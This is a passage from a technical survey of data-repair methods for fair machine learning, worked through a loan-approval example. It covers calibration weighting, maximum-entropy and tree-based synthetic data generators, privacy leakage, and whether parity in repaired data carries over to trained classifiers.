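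minimise Σ G(w_k, d_k) subject to Σ w_k x_k = t.

Here x_k lists the person's known attributes and G is a distance. The solution is w_k = d_k F(λ·x_k), where F depends on the distance. As in debiasing, F is linear for a chi-square distance and exponential for raking. Linear factors can produce negative weights, and exponential factors can make some weights extremely large. Deville and Särndal also give versions that keep every weight within chosen limits.

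They prove that in large samples all these distances lead to estimates with nearly the same variance, so the choice between them can rest on convenience and the range of the weights. This result doesn't carry over to debiasing. Design weights are right on average, so the correction they need shrinks towards zero as the sample grows. A lender's bias does not shrink with more data, and a million applications in the same proportions would still give an odds ratio of 3.5. The choice of prior and distance therefore matters however much data the lender has.

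Calibration is now routine. INSEE, the French statistical office, also describes it as finding the weights closest to the initial weights that match known totals. *AI and the Division of Labor in Public Sector Jobs and Teams* (2025) uses raking to make a sample of public-sector vacancies match the known number of staff in each department, grade and profession. *Sample Debiasing in the Themis Open World Database System (Extended Version)* (2020) applies calibration inside a database, so that queries on a biased sample return estimates for the whole population.

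*Making Online Polls More Accurate* (2025) points out that raking to totals for single attributes ignores interactions between those attributes, and that even a very large sample can give wrong answers if the attributes do not fully explain who ended up in it. *balance* (2023), which presents a software package for such corrections, advises against using raking weights to draw conclusions about a subgroup if data on combinations of attributes exist. These warnings apply to the loan file because approval rates within group B are a conclusion about a subgroup.

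The reference must also describe the right population. *Mosaic* (2019), which describes another database system, explains that fitting a sample to the totals of a broader population is likely to make answers about the population of interest less accurate. Suppose group B makes up half of a city's adults but 40% of loan applicants. A census would support a target of 50% if the lender's reputation had discouraged people in B from applying, but not if they were simply less likely to want a loan.

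Even with the right totals, the best distance depends on how the sample differs from the population. *Constrained Inference When the Sampled and Target Populations Differ* (Yi and Bhattacharya, 2016) compares both directions of KL divergence and two chi-square distances. Each gives the maximum likelihood estimate under a different assumption about how the two populations differ, and raking is right when they differ by multiplying factors, one for each constraint. The paper tests the methods on an American health survey in which one of two income classes made up 53% of the sample but 32% of the census. Constraints based on the census brought all four estimates closer to the true table, though one of the chi-square distances did worst of the four. In simulations, raking usually did best when the constraints limited totals, but not when they specified which cells should be larger than others.

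### Does a biased sample deserve to be the reference?

Naszodi argues that social scientists often misuse raking to build counterfactual tables, which describe populations that might have existed under other conditions. In Naszodi's view, raking is suited to completing a population table, using a random sample for the relationship between two attributes and outside sources for the totals. Naszodi cites Stephan and Deming's own warning that their algorithm is "not by itself useful for prediction".

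Her example is marriage between Americans with different levels of education. Comparisons that preserve odds ratios suggest that social cohesion between education groups weakened steadily from 1980 to 2010. A method that instead preserves a rank-based measure of association shows cohesion rising and then falling, which agrees better with surveys of what people wanted in a partner. Naszodi helped to develop the second method, and evidence about marriage doesn't show which measure a lender should preserve. But the distinction applies to debiasing, because a file without discrimination is a counterfactual and the lender distrusts the relationship between group and outcome in the sample.

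The best reason to use the sample as the prior is that it may be the lender's only evidence of other patterns, such as how income relates to approval. The reweighted prior is a compromise that drops the sample's evidence on group and outcome and keeps the rest. It fails if bias also shaped the rest, for example if the lender demanded higher incomes from group B.

Jiang and Nachum reverse the roles by taking the unknown true labels as the reference, and *A Pre-processing Method for Fairness in Ranking* (2021) builds on the same idea for systems that rank items. *On Optimal Steering to Achieve Exact Fairness* instead looks for the nearest "ideal" distribution, on which the most accurate classifier is also exactly fair. These methods interpret the repaired data differently, but they all calculate it from the observed sample. Reinterpreting the reference changes the results little without new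 evidence, which is why Jiang and Nachum's correction of the loan file came so close to Kamiran and Calders'.

A census can supply group shares and perhaps incomes, but not the approval rates of a fair lender. Repayment records come closer, though the lender has none for the people it refused. It could get them by approving a small random sample of applicants regardless of its usual criteria and waiting to see who repays. That would provide a figure for each cell, meaning each combination of group and outcome. Deville and Särndal prefer cell counts, when available, to separate totals for group and outcome, provided no cell in the sample is too small. The prior would then affect only how weight is distributed within each cell.

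Repayment data might not support parity. If 55% of group A and 50% of group B repaid, a table based on repayment would have a statistical rate of 0.91, and the lender would have to choose between matching the evidence and equalising the rates. Past discrimination could also have caused part of the difference, for instance by leaving group B with lower savings. *Recovering from Biased Data* (2019) shows that the repair needed to recover the truth depends on how the bias arose, and a prior cannot supply that information.

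## Whether to give probability to records nobody observed

Celis and colleagues optimise over the whole domain because reweighting cannot produce records that are missing from the file. But a larger domain only matters if the best solution puts probability on unobserved records, and there is no reason for it to do so under several common choices of prior and distance.

### When the larger domain changes nothing

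If the loan file had ten more yes/no columns, it would allow 4,096 possible records. The lender could search over all distributions on those records, or only over weights for the observed ones.

If the prior q covers only observed records and the distance is KL(p||q), searching the whole domain gives the same solution as searching only the observed records, whatever the constraints. This is because any distribution p that gives probability to an unobserved record is infinitely far from q. If no weights on the observed records satisfy the constraints, no distribution over the whole domain satisfies them at a finite distance either. Celis and colleagues include this restriction in their definition of the problem by requiring p(x) = 0 wherever q(x) = 0.

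TV permits unobserved records, but the lender may not need them. Assume that the constraints concern only cell totals and that every cell contains at least one applicant. Take any distribution p that satisfies the constraints, keep its cell totals, and spread each total over the cell's observed records in the prior's proportions. Call the result p′, and write P(c) and Q(c) for the probability of cell c under p and q. Then

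TV(p′, q) = ½ Σ |P(c) − Q(c)| ≤ ½ Σ |p(x) − q(x)| = TV(p, q),

where the first sum runs over cells and the second over records. The inequality holds because increases and decreases within a cell can cancel when one adds them up. Moving all the probability onto observed records therefore never increases the distance, so at least one optimal solution stays on the sample. The argument also works for chi-square and KL(q||p), because grouping records into cells never increases an f-divergence.

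The total variation (TV) problem usually has other optimal solutions that give probability to records nobody observed. For example, when a solver raises group B's approval rate to 48%, it can give the extra weight to an invented applicant with any income and occupation, and the distance is the same as if the weight had gone to real applicants.

### Empty cells and similar records

An empty cell forces the solution to give probability to records outside the sample. If the lender had approved nobody from group B and wanted parity at a positive approval rate, some probability would have to go to approved members of B whom nobody observed. KL(p||q) doesn't allow this. TV and KL(q||p) do, but they don't distinguish between the possible new records, because the prior is zero for all of them. An approved applicant with no income would add the same amount to the distance as one with a high income.

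The Wasserstein distance does help with this choice, and it can favour giving probability to unobserved records even when no cell is empty. An example is the earlier version of the loan file in which refused members of A earn $20,000 and approved members earn $30,000 or $60,000. Suppose that changing the outcome adds 1 to the distance between two records, as does each $10,000 difference in income. Xiong and colleagues let weight move only to observed records, so weight on an approved member can only move to a refused one who earns $20,000, a distance of at least 2. If weight can move to any record in the domain, it can go to a refused applicant with the same income, a distance of 1.

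Moving the required 7.2 units in group A then adds 7.2 to the total distance instead of 14.4. The group's average income stays at $35,000, whereas it falls to $33,800 if the repair uses only records in the sample. In effect, the repair keeps each applicant's attributes and changes some outcomes, as massaging does, so the legal objection to altered records applies again.

### What the maximum entropy method generates

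Celis and colleagues get beyond the sample by smoothing, which means spreading part of the prior over every possible record. Their solution is the prior, a blend q = C·u + (1 − C)·w of the uniform distribution and the reweighted records, multiplied by exp(λ·x) and rescaled. To see what this produces, define two sums:

g_u = Σ u(x) exp(λ·x), over the whole domain

g_w = Σ w(x) exp(λ·x), over the observed records

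The rescaling constant is C g_u + (1 − C) g_w, so the solution is

p(x) = m × u(x) exp(λ·x) / g_u + (1 − m) × w(x) exp(λ·x) / g_w,

with m = C g_u / ( C g_u + (1 − C) g_w ).

Each fraction is a distribution, so the solution is a mixture of two parts. In the first part, u is constant and exp(λ·x) is a product with one factor per attribute, so all attributes are independent. Attribute i is "yes" with probability exp(λ_i) / (1 + exp(λ_i)). The second part consists of the real records with new weights.

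This form gives a simpler way to generate records than the paper's attribute-by-attribute procedure. With probability m, the program draws every attribute independently. Otherwise it picks a real record at random, according to the new weights. The form also shows that every record nobody observed comes from the independent draws, so its income, occupation, group and outcome are unrelated.

The share m equals C when all multipliers are zero, and in the plain loan file with C = 0.5 it is almost exactly one half. With many rare attributes it can be much smaller. Take twenty yes/no attributes that are independent in the weighted records, where each is a "yes" for 10% of people, and set all the targets to 10% as well. With C = 0.5, the optimal multipliers are all about −0.33, and the mixture looks like this:

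| | Independent part | Real records |
|---|---|---|
| Share of generated records | 8% | 92% |
| Chance of a "yes" on each attribute | 42% | 7% |
| Average number of "yes" answers out of 20 | 8.3 | 1.5 |

The uniform distribution starts with far too many "yes" answers. The negative multipliers reduce its share but do not make its records realistic. One generated person in thirteen has about eight rare attributes. A user therefore cannot tell from the setting C how much of the output is invented, but can calculate this share, m, once the solver has finished.

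### Fairness through dilution

The independent part satisfies parity perfectly only because it contains no information about who should get a loan. If both parts of the mixture have the same averages, mixing them reduces the covariance between any two attributes (how strongly they vary together) by the fraction m. A model trained on such data may treat the groups more equally because it has learned less about every group.

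*Portable Causal Fairness Across Synthetic Data Generator Families* (Golob, Pentyala and De Cock, 2026) measures this effect in other generators. Most of these create each column from its causes in a causal graph. To cut a link, the program replaces the cause's true value with a random value from the data. One version cuts every causal path from group to outcome, and a milder one keeps paths through attributes the user considers legitimate, such as education.

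The cuts reduced the gap between groups, but often made predictions much worse. With TabPFN, a pretrained model for tables, the full cut on Adult lowered the gap in predicted high incomes from 0.200 to 0.056, but the classifier's AUC fell from 0.846 to 0.489, which is no better than guessing.

In a larger study of 11 datasets, Golob and colleagues scrambled the generated outcomes at random until the classifier's AUC had fallen as much as it did with the cut. With TabPFN, this noise alone closed 98% as much of the gap as the full cut did, and 82% as much as the milder cut. With a diffusion model, which generates data by gradually removing noise, the figures were 96% and 75%. Most of the apparent gain in fairness could therefore be achieved without knowing which relationships were unfair. Nobody has published the same control for the maximum entropy method, but it is worth running because the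 method's accuracy on Adult was close to that of a constant guess.

### Impossible people

Drawing attributes independently also produces people who cannot exist. Adult has a column for family relationship, with "husband" and "wife" among its six categories. Celis and colleagues left this column out of their version. If it were included, male wives and female husbands would receive a sixth of the probability under the uniform distribution and a twelfth under the prior at C = 0.5.

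More sophisticated generators have the same problem. Panagiotou, Ronval and colleagues (2025), in *TABFAIRGDT*, found no male wives or female husbands in the real data, but four of the six fair generators they tested produced them. They suggest that such records might improve measured fairness by confusing the classifier. They did not test this, but the effect would be another form of dilution. They also warn that, in medical data, a generator could create records of pregnant men, or of women with testicular cancer.

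The maximum entropy method can easily exclude a few known impossible combinations. A lender can merge sex and relationship into one attribute that lists only the possible pairs, and the computation remains fast. But someone has to know the impossible pairs in advance, and rules that involve many columns would make the merged attribute very large.

### Real people in artificial data

Celis and colleagues list privacy as one advantage of artificial records, but the mixture form shows that a share 1 − m of these records are exact copies of real ones.

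Copies are easy to recognise in a large domain. Suppose an organisation releases 10,000 generated records, half of them copies drawn uniformly, with replacement, from the records of 5,000 distinct people. About 1,300 of those people will appear at least twice. If the multipliers are small and the domain has 10^11 possible records, the other 5,000 records will almost never repeat, so practically every repeated record belongs to a real person.

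Differential privacy, the standard formal guarantee, would prevent this. Under it, changing one person's record can alter the probability of any output by a factor of at most e^ε, where a smaller ε means more privacy. With 5,000 people who have distinct records on twenty yes/no attributes, an m of one half and multipliers near zero, a generated record is about 211 times as likely to match a particular person's if that person is in the data. So ε is at least 5.3 for one record, and releasing more records weakens the protection further. Golob and colleagues describe an ε of 1 as a tight budget that an institution might use for a whole release.

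Methods other than maximum entropy also have this weakness. Angelozzi and Arcolezi (2026) point out in *Where to Intervene?* that generators without formal protection can memorise training records, which lets attackers work out who was in the data or reconstruct sensitive attributes. *Can Synthetic Data be Fair and Private?* (2025) assesses privacy by the distance between the real and synthetic distributions, but such a distance does not show whether particular records are copies, so it cannot replace a guarantee.

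### The case for smoothing

Despite these problems, a lender may have good reasons to give probability to unobserved records. When a dataset has many attributes, the absence of a record is weak evidence that no such person exists. A flexible model can also fit the peculiarities of a few heavily weighted applicants, and smoothing would at least add some variety to their cells.

Giving the uniform distribution weight C is like adding N × C/(1 − C) imaginary applicants, spread evenly over the domain, to the N real ones. With C = 0.5, there are as many imaginary applicants as real ones. This may be reasonable with 100 real applicants, but a lender with a million would be adding a million imaginary ones, although it needs them far less. Adding a fixed number k would be easier to justify. It corresponds to C = k/(N + k), which shrinks as N grows.

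Smoothing also fills empty cells, but not necessarily fairly. Suppose the lender approved 36 of the 60 applicants from A and none of the 40 from B. The weighting algorithm of Celis and colleagues weights only observed records, so B still has no approvals under w. Their proof that w satisfies parity relies on an unstated assumption that every cell contains a record. With C = 0.5, the prior has an approval rate of 42% in A and 28% in B. If the targets are equally sized groups and an overall approval rate of 36%, the final rates are 43% and 29%, a statistical rate of 0.67. All the approved members of B come from the independent part, so a model can't learn from them what a creditworthy applicant from B looks like.

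Researchers working on newer generators also hope to help groups with few records. *FairDiffuseVQVAE* (2026) lists broader coverage of under-represented groups among the promises of synthetic data. The review *Harnessing Synthetic Data from Generative AI for Statistical Inference* (2026) describes how CTGAN, a neural generator, selects rare categories during training so that it learns to produce them.

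However, producing more records from a group does not make its outcomes fairer, as the results of King and Zeng's weighting scheme on Adult showed. *FairDiffuseVQVAE* draws the protected attribute from a uniform distribution, which guarantees only that the groups are the same size. The paper nevertheless concludes that the output satisfies demographic parity by construction.

### Generators that learn how attributes depend on each other

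A better way to create unobserved records is to learn which attributes go together. TabFairGDT, by Panagiotou and colleagues, does this with decision trees. It draws the first column from the data, then trains one tree to predict the second column from the first, another to predict the third from the first two, and so on. To generate a value, the program follows the tree to a leaf and draws from the real values there. Because each leaf groups similar people, the program can produce combinations of attributes that nobody in the data has, while still preserving strong patterns. It generates the protected attribute after all the features, which is why it produced no records of men listed as wives.

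The outcome comes last, and the fairness correction applies only to this step. The program estimates how much switching the prediction in each leaf would reduce the gap between groups, and how much accuracy it would cost. It selects the leaves with the best ratio until the gap would close. In these leaves, it changes the probability p of a favourable outcome to

(1 − s) p + s (1 − p),

where the user chooses s between 0 and 1. A leaf with an 80% chance of a favourable outcome moves to 62% at s = 0.3 and to 20% at s = 1. (The paper's own example gives 0% at s = 1, which does not match its formula.)

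Panagiotou and colleagues tested the method with s = 1 on six datasets, training models on generated data and evaluating them on real people's records. On average, the method reduced the gap in favourable predictions by 48% and AUC by just under 2%. On Adult, the gap fell from 0.178 to 0.078 and AUC from 0.926 to 0.906. Generating 10,000 records with ten features took about one second, compared with 11 seconds for the fastest competing method.

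The generated data also looked realistic. A classifier trained to tell real from generated records achieved an AUC of only 0.54, where random guessing would give 0.5. The median distance from generated records to real ones was about the same as the distance between real records, which Panagiotou and colleagues interpret as a sign that the method had not overfitted. However, the median could be this high even if many generated records were exact copies of real ones, and the method has no formal privacy guarantee.

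PrivCI, by Ghahramanpour and Milani, connects the attributes in a tree, adding one link at a time. It favours strongly related pairs but chooses with some randomness to protect privacy. It skips any link that would create a path from the protected attribute to the outcome that doesn't pass through a legitimate factor. For every linked pair, it then counts how often each combination of values occurs and adds noise to the counts. Finally, it fits a distribution to the noisy counts and draws artificial records from it.

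Without the privacy and fairness requirements, this would also be a projection. If one scores links by mutual information, the best tree gives the tree-shaped distribution P that minimises KL(data ‖ P). PrivCI uses a different score that needs less noise. The tree itself smooths the data, because it keeps the relationships along its links and discards any others that those links cannot reproduce.

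Ghahramanpour and Milani compared PrivCI with PreFair, an earlier method that rules out certain links before building the tree. Models trained on PrivCI's data had a higher AUC on four of five datasets, by 0.04 on Dutch census data, 0.05 on German Credit, 0.09 on COMPAS and 0.10 on law school records, with no difference on Adult. Both methods removed the unwanted dependence in the data about equally well. Both also reduced differences in the models' error rates, but PrivCI did this significantly better only on the Dutch and law school data.

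### Thin groups in synthetic data

These generators learn a small group's patterns from few records, so they may represent it least accurately. Andrey, Le Bars and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Disparate Impact in Synthetic Data Generation*, using nearly 490,000 American census survey records with about ten times as many white people as black people. They measured how faithfully generators reproduce each group and did not try to remove bias. For every pair of attributes, they calculated the TV distance between the real and synthetic data.

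The table shows the average distances, multiplied by 100, for two generators. MST is the tree method that PrivCI modifies, run here without privacy noise. AIM can capture relationships among three attributes and is run with an ε of 10.

| Generator | White men | White women | Black men | Black women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIM, one model for everyone | 1.95 | 2.12 | 8.22 | 8.10 |
| AIM, one model per group | 1.41 | 1.40 | 4.44 | 4.59 |
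| MST, one model for everyone | 7.55 | 6.94 | 16.04 | 16.39 |
| MST, one model per group | 4.81 | 5.00 | 6.91 | 6.32 |

Andrey and colleagues distinguish two causes. A group may have too few records for reliable estimates, or the generator may be too simple for that group's patterns. In experiments with artificial data, either cause alone put a group at a disadvantage, and the disadvantage was greater with both. Some programs also chose a structure that suited the majority but was too simple for the minority.

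Training a separate model for each group avoids the last problem and made the data more faithful in the table, but closer data did not always produce better classifiers. With MST, separate models more than halved the distance for black men, but the AUC lost by training on synthetic instead of real data rose from 8 to 16 points. With AIM, the loss for black men fell slightly, from 1.4 to 1.2 points. A lender that hopes to help a group with few records by adding artificial ones should therefore check accuracy within that group, because neither a small average distance nor good overall accuracy guarantees that the classifier is accurate there.

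### Separating new records from smoothing

To test whether unobserved records themselves help, a researcher would have to add them without weakening the relationships between attributes. The researcher could make two training files with the same joint distribution for every pair of attributes, one containing only observed records and the other also including new ones. The share of records with a given pair of values is linear in the record weights, so making the first file is an ordinary reweighting problem, although a small sample may not be able to match every target share.

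The researcher would then train the same model on both files and test it separately on held-out people whose combination of attributes occurs in the original data and on those whose combination does not. If new records help, the benefit should be clearer for the second group. Training on a third file, with observed records and partly scrambled outcomes, would show how much fairness can come from noise alone.

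Nobody seems to have published this comparison, but some experiments cover parts of it. Celis and colleagues varied C, which changes both the number of new records and the amount of dilution. The small COMPAS dataset has far more defendants than possible records, which left little room for new ones, so the effects of C must be almost entirely due to dilution. The large version of the dataset has plenty of room, but accuracy again fell as C approached 1, and the experiment cannot show whether the new records had any benefit that dilution cancelled out. Panagiotou and colleagues did not include a reweighted file among their baselines.

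Angelozzi and Arcolezi make a more direct comparison by applying the same fairness methods to real and to synthetic data. They used four datasets and repeated each experiment with 20 random seeds. Reweighing reduced the gap between groups in favourable predictions on synthetic data too, but the models were less accurate than those trained on reweighed real data. But the synthetic data also contained privacy noise, which could explain the lower accuracy.

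Golob and colleagues added their cuts to the same benchmark, using MST with an ε of 10. On Adult, the gap was 0.073 without correction, 0.085 with reweighing and 0.006 with the full cut. On COMPAS, it was 0.190 without correction, 0.093 with reweighing and 0.148 with the full cut. But all the classifiers were trained on synthetic records, and their accuracy was within about a percentage point of that from always predicting the more common outcome.

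## Whether a model trained on the repaired data is fair

Parity in a dataset does not guarantee parity in the decisions of a model trained on it. Suppose a repaired loan dataset has an approval rate of 48% in both groups, A and B. Half the applicants in group A have an approval probability of 0.90 and the other half 0.06, while everyone in group B has a probability of 0.48. A model that learns these probabilities perfectly and approves everyone above 0.5 will approve half of group A and nobody in group B.

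The cut-off determines which group the model accepts less often. At 0.4, the same model accepts all of B and half of A. No cut-off between 0.06 and 0.90 gives equal acceptance rates, and outside that range the model accepts everybody or rejects everybody.

### When parity carries over

Calmon and colleagues show that parity carries over if the model reproduces the outcome probabilities in the repaired data and may use the group. Let d be the group, x̂ and ŷ the repaired features and outcome, and ỹ the model's decision. Then

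P(ỹ | d) = Σ P(ỹ | x̂, d) P(x̂ | d) ≈ Σ P(ŷ | x̂, d) P(x̂ | d) = P(ŷ | d),

where the sums run over all combinations of features. Each group's approval rate is therefore the one in the repaired data. But the argument requires the model to approve an applicant with a probability of 0.48 in 48% of cases, as if by lottery. A lender that uses a cut-off breaks this condition.

A model that does not take group as an input learns P(ŷ | x̂), which averages over both groups. Parity in the repaired data then carries over to the model's predictions only if applicants with the same features have the same approval probability, whatever their group.

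The earlier example with steady incomes shows how much these conditions matter. In group A, 90% of approved and 50% of refused applicants have a steady income, while in group B, 40% of both do. After Kamiran and Calders' reweighing, the approval probability in A is 62% with a steady income and 16% without one, and in B it is 48% either way. A model that cannot see the group learns 58% and 34%. If new applicants resemble the original ones, the approval rates are:

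| How the model decides | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| By lottery, using the group | 50% | 48% |
| By lottery, without the group | 52% | 44% |
| Cut-off of 0.5, using the group | 74% | 0% |
| Cut-off of 0.5, without the group | 74% | 40% |

The small gap in the first row arises because reweighing lowers the share of A with a steady income from 74% to 69% in the training data, while new applicants keep the original mix. Calmon and colleagues' method avoids this by altering new applicants' records too.

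Here, reweighing changes all the probabilities but moves none of them across the 0.5 cut-off, so a model trained on the repaired data would make exactly the same decisions as one trained on the original file. Because steady incomes are more common in A, a model that uses only income could achieve exact parity only if its decisions did not depend on income.

### Data meant to serve every task

One way to ensure parity at every cut-off is to make the features independent of group, as del Barrio and colleagues' transport repair does. Any model that uses only the repaired features then satisfies parity, if the lender also repairs new applicants' features.

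That guarantee holds only for the population used to design the repair. Lechner, Ben-David and colleagues prove in *Impossibility results for fair representations* (2021) that no useful set of repaired features can guarantee parity for every population. A model that does not give everyone the same decision must approve some people in one group and refuse some in the other. In a population made up only of these people, the two groups' approval rates differ by 100 percentage points.

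Lechner and colleagues illustrate the problem with a training file of 10,000 people from one group and 20,000 from the other, and a bank branch where the groups have 80 and 37 applicants. But a change in group sizes alone would not affect a fixed model's approval rate for each group. Parity fails when the mix of applicants within a group changes, for instance because a branch opens near a university.

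Lechner and colleagues also consider equalised odds, which requires equal error rates in both groups among people with the same true outcome. Suppose two organisations use the same repaired features, one to predict loan repayment and the other to predict insurance claims. If the features allow perfect predictions for both tasks, a malicious lender could use the claims model to decide on loans. For the features to ensure fairness even under this kind of misuse, each model would need equal error rates when judged against the other task's outcome. They prove that this is impossible for two different tasks unless, in each task, the true outcome is equally common in both groups.

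The proof depends on the user being malicious. A lender that only wanted accuracy would choose the perfect repayment model, which makes no errors and so satisfies equalised odds. Someone releasing data to honest but indifferent users can therefore hope for fairer models than the theorem implies. *Fair Representation* (2021) gives approximate guarantees for several fairness criteria at once when the tasks are unknown, and exact ones when the groups' outcome rates are equal.

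Making all features independent of group may also destroy more information than necessary. *Task-tailored Pre-processing* (Sohn, Lin and Song, 2026) measures dependence by the highest possible correlation between any function of the features and any function of the group. A model's prediction is a function of the features, so its dependence on group can never exceed theirs. If the two groups shop at different supermarkets and this has nothing to do with repayment, a repair that removes all dependence will still alter the supermarket column.

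Sohn and colleagues instead penalise only the dependence between group and the predictions of a model trained on the repaired data. They derive conditions under which other models trained on the same data also become fairer. In a small simulation, they tested three kinds of regression model not used to design the repair, and all three balanced fairness and accuracy better than they did with two methods that repair the features as a whole. However, the person repairing the data must know what users will predict.

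### Distributions whose best classifier is fair

*On Optimal Steering to Achieve Exact Fairness* also assumes that users want accurate models, but lets them weigh errors differently. If a bad loan costs four times as much as turning away a good customer, the lender should approve applicants whose probability of repaying is at least 4/(4 + 1) = 0.8. The paper calls a distribution "ideal" if the best classifier is exactly fair for every such weighting. The probabilities must then be spread in the same way in both groups, not just have the same average.

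For one feature that follows a normal (bell-shaped) distribution in each cell, the paper gives simple conditions. Let m be the mean and s the standard deviation, with 1 for approved and 0 for refused applicants:

(m_A1 − m_A0) / s_A1 = (m_B1 − m_B0) / s_B1

s_A1 / s_A0 = s_B1 / s_B0

The odds of approval must also be the same in both groups. Under these conditions the feature distinguishes good from bad applicants equally well in each group, and the best classifier satisfies statistical parity, equal opportunity and equalised odds together. The paper also describes the conditions as necessary, but this overlooks the case where high values of the feature favour applicants in A and low values favour them in B, which can be just as informative in both groups.

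Kamiran and Calders' reweighing equalises the odds but does not change the means and standard deviations within each cell, so the new method can serve as a second stage after it.

Suppose the reweighed loan file includes a credit score, and treat approved applicants as creditworthy. In group A, creditworthy applicants average 700 points and the others 600. In group B, the averages are 650 and 600. The standard deviation is 50 in every cell, so the score is twice as informative in A. Among ideal distributions that change only group B, the nearest is the one with the smallest KL divergence from the original, taking the new distribution as the first argument. It gives group B averages of 668 for creditworthy applicants and 584 for the others, with a standard deviation of 42. The paper calls a change to the disadvantaged group alone "affirmative action", but in this example it lowers the scores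 of the refused members of B by about 16 points on average.

The table compares three ways of treating group B. In the second, the lender trains a model on the ideal data but judges real applicants by their actual scores.

| | Group A | B, reweighing only | B, ideal training data, actual scores | B, ideal training data, altered scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approved, cut-off 0.5 | 48% | 46% | 48% | 48% |
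| Approved, cut-off 0.8 | 31% | 9% | 28% | 31% |
| Creditworthy people approved, cut-off 0.5 | 83% | 66% | 67% | 83% |
| Creditworthy people approved, cut-off 0.8 | 61% | 17% | 45% | 61% |

Reweighing looks adequate at a cut-off of 0.5 but fails badly when the lender becomes more cautious. Training on ideal data nearly restores parity at both cut-offs but does much less for equal opportunity, because the actual scores are still less informative in group B. In the table, only altering the applicants' scores closes the equal-opportunity gap, but the altered scores would no longer describe the applicants.

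To limit this problem, the paper gives a theorem that the equal opportunity gap on the original distribution is at most √(8 KL). In the example, this limit is 0.52 and the actual gap at a cut-off of 0.5 is 0.16. But the theorem cannot hold in general, because the divergence over the whole file can be small even when the divergence within a small group is large. If B made up only 1% of the file, the overall divergence would be 40 times smaller and the limit would fall to 0.08, while the gap would still be 0.16.

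Finding the nearest ideal distribution is a convex problem if only group B can change. A's side of each condition is then a known number, so multiplying out the fractions makes the conditions linear in B's means and standard deviations. If all four cells can change, the conditions contain products of unknowns and the problem is no longer convex. For a single feature, one can search over a grid of ratios between the two groups' standard deviations, solving for the rest by formula at each ratio. Xiong and colleagues handle an unknown approval rate in much the same way.

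The paper also applies the method to the internal representations of language models, the lists of numbers that a model computes from a text. In one test, a classifier used representations from Llama-2 7B to predict people's occupations from short online biographies. For each occupation, the researchers compared how often the classifier correctly identified the men and the women who had it. Shifting the representations towards an ideal distribution reduced these gaps, often at least as much as two existing methods did. All the methods were between 77% and 79% accurate.

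In a second test, the researchers steered Llama-3 8B towards writing more joyful film reviews. The steering worked less well for horror films than for comedies. A moderate correction made the horror reviews more joyful, but a large one distorted the steering and reduced its effect. Neither test shows how the method would perform on a loan file, where attributes such as employment status do not follow a bell curve.

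### When repair makes a model more accurate

Fairness usually seems to reduce accuracy because researchers test models on the original labels. If those labels are biased, repairing the data can help a model predict the true labels more accurately. *Recovering from Biased Data* examines when this happens.

The paper assumes that the best possible rule accepts the same share of both groups, and that the true label differs from this rule's prediction with the same probability η for everyone. Bias then either leaves some creditworthy members of group B out of the file or labels some of them as not creditworthy.

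Either kind of bias can make an ordinary model refuse all of B. Suppose the best rule would accept 300 members of B, of whom 200 are creditworthy. If two thirds of the creditworthy ones are missing from the data, about 67 remain, along with the 100 who are not creditworthy. Refusing all of them then produces about 67 errors on the recorded data, while accepting them produces 100.

Reweighting corrects either bias when it occurs alone. If both groups in the loan file are equally creditworthy, half of B's true approvals were recorded as refusals. The paper's formula then gives each recorded approval in B a weight of 3.5, so the 12 approvals count as 42 against 28 refusals, and B's approval rate rises to 60%, the same as A's. Kamiran and Calders' weights would instead bring both groups to 48%, distorting the labels of group A, which are correct in this model.

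When both biases occur together, reweighting can fail. Suppose B has 240 members, of whom 60 are creditworthy, and a rule can identify those 60 perfectly. Two thirds of the other 180 are missing from the file, and half of the creditworthy members are wrongly labelled negative. The file then contains 30 positive and 90 negative labels, which gives the correct positive rate of 25%, so reweighting changes nothing. But only 30 of the 60 creditworthy people have a positive label, so accepting all 60 matches the recorded labels no better than refusing everybody.

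The alternative is to constrain the model during training. The table shows which approaches recover the best rule when there is enough data, the labels are not too noisy and group B is not too large.

| Bias in group B | Reweighting | Equal opportunity | Equalised odds | Statistical parity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Creditworthy people missing | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Creditworthy people mislabelled | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
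| Both | No | Yes | No | No |

Equal opportunity works because both biases affect creditworthy people at random, so the best rule still accepts the same share of the recorded positives in each group. Under this constraint, a model that refused all of B would also have to refuse every positive in A, and so would make many errors. If B makes up at most a third of the population and η is below 1/4, the constraint is enough to recover the best rule however strong the bias is, as long as some correct records remain.

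Statistical parity fails when people are missing, because the best rule no longer accepts equal shares of the recorded members of each group. If half of each group is creditworthy and half of B's creditworthy members are missing, a perfect rule accepts 50% of A but only a third of the recorded members of B. Contrary to what the paper says, parity does not seem to fail when people are only mislabelled. Wrong labels do not change whom a rule accepts, so the best rule still satisfies parity. A short calculation shows that this rule makes the fewest errors against the recorded labels under the same condition as for equal opportunity.

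All of this assumes that the groups are equally creditworthy, which no one can confirm from the biased file. The weights also depend on the type of bias. The last example shows that a file can have the correct approval rate and still be badly biased.

### Correcting the model instead of the data

If the aim is a fair model, one could project the model instead of the data. Alghamdi and colleagues start with a model that gives each applicant a probability of approval and look for the nearest model that satisfies the fairness constraints. They measure distance by the average divergence between the old and new predictions. The population of applicants stays fixed, so statistical parity and equalised odds are linear constraints on the model.

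For exact parity between two groups and KL divergence with the new model first, their solution reduces to

new odds = old odds × exp( κ × ( P(B | x) − P(B) ) ),

where P(B | x) is the probability that an applicant with features x belongs to group B, and κ is a number chosen to achieve parity. The more an applicant resembles members of B, the more the odds rise. If the model may use the group and the loan file has no other columns, κ is log 3.5. The odds are then multiplied by 0.61 in A and 2.12 in B, the same factors as in Jiang and Nachum's method.

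The formula only adjusts the model's output, although Alghamdi and colleagues searched over all models, including ones that would need retraining. An organisation therefore needs only a good prediction of the outcome and a good prediction of the group. Both must be well calibrated. For example, about 30% of the people given a 30% probability should turn out to be positive. Alghamdi and colleagues leave open how errors in these predictions affect the result.

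Model projection does not solve the cut-off problem either, because its constraints apply to average probabilities. In the opening example, both groups already average 0.48, so the projection would change nothing, and a cut-off of 0.5 would still exclude all of B.

Choosing a separate cut-off for each group addresses the problem directly. *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm* (2026) evaluates this technique, which works on any classifier already in use because it needs only the scores. In the opening example, the lender would also have to randomise some decisions, because everyone in B has the same score. The lender would also have to know each applicant's group and openly apply different standards, which may be unlawful.

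### Repairing the weights during training

*Projected Boosting with Fairness Constraints* applies the projection during training. Each round of boosting trains a simple model on the projected weights, then uses the unprojected weights, which emphasise the records that earlier models got wrong, to set how much that model's vote counts. Using the unprojected weights for this step preserves the standard proof that boosting reduces training errors.

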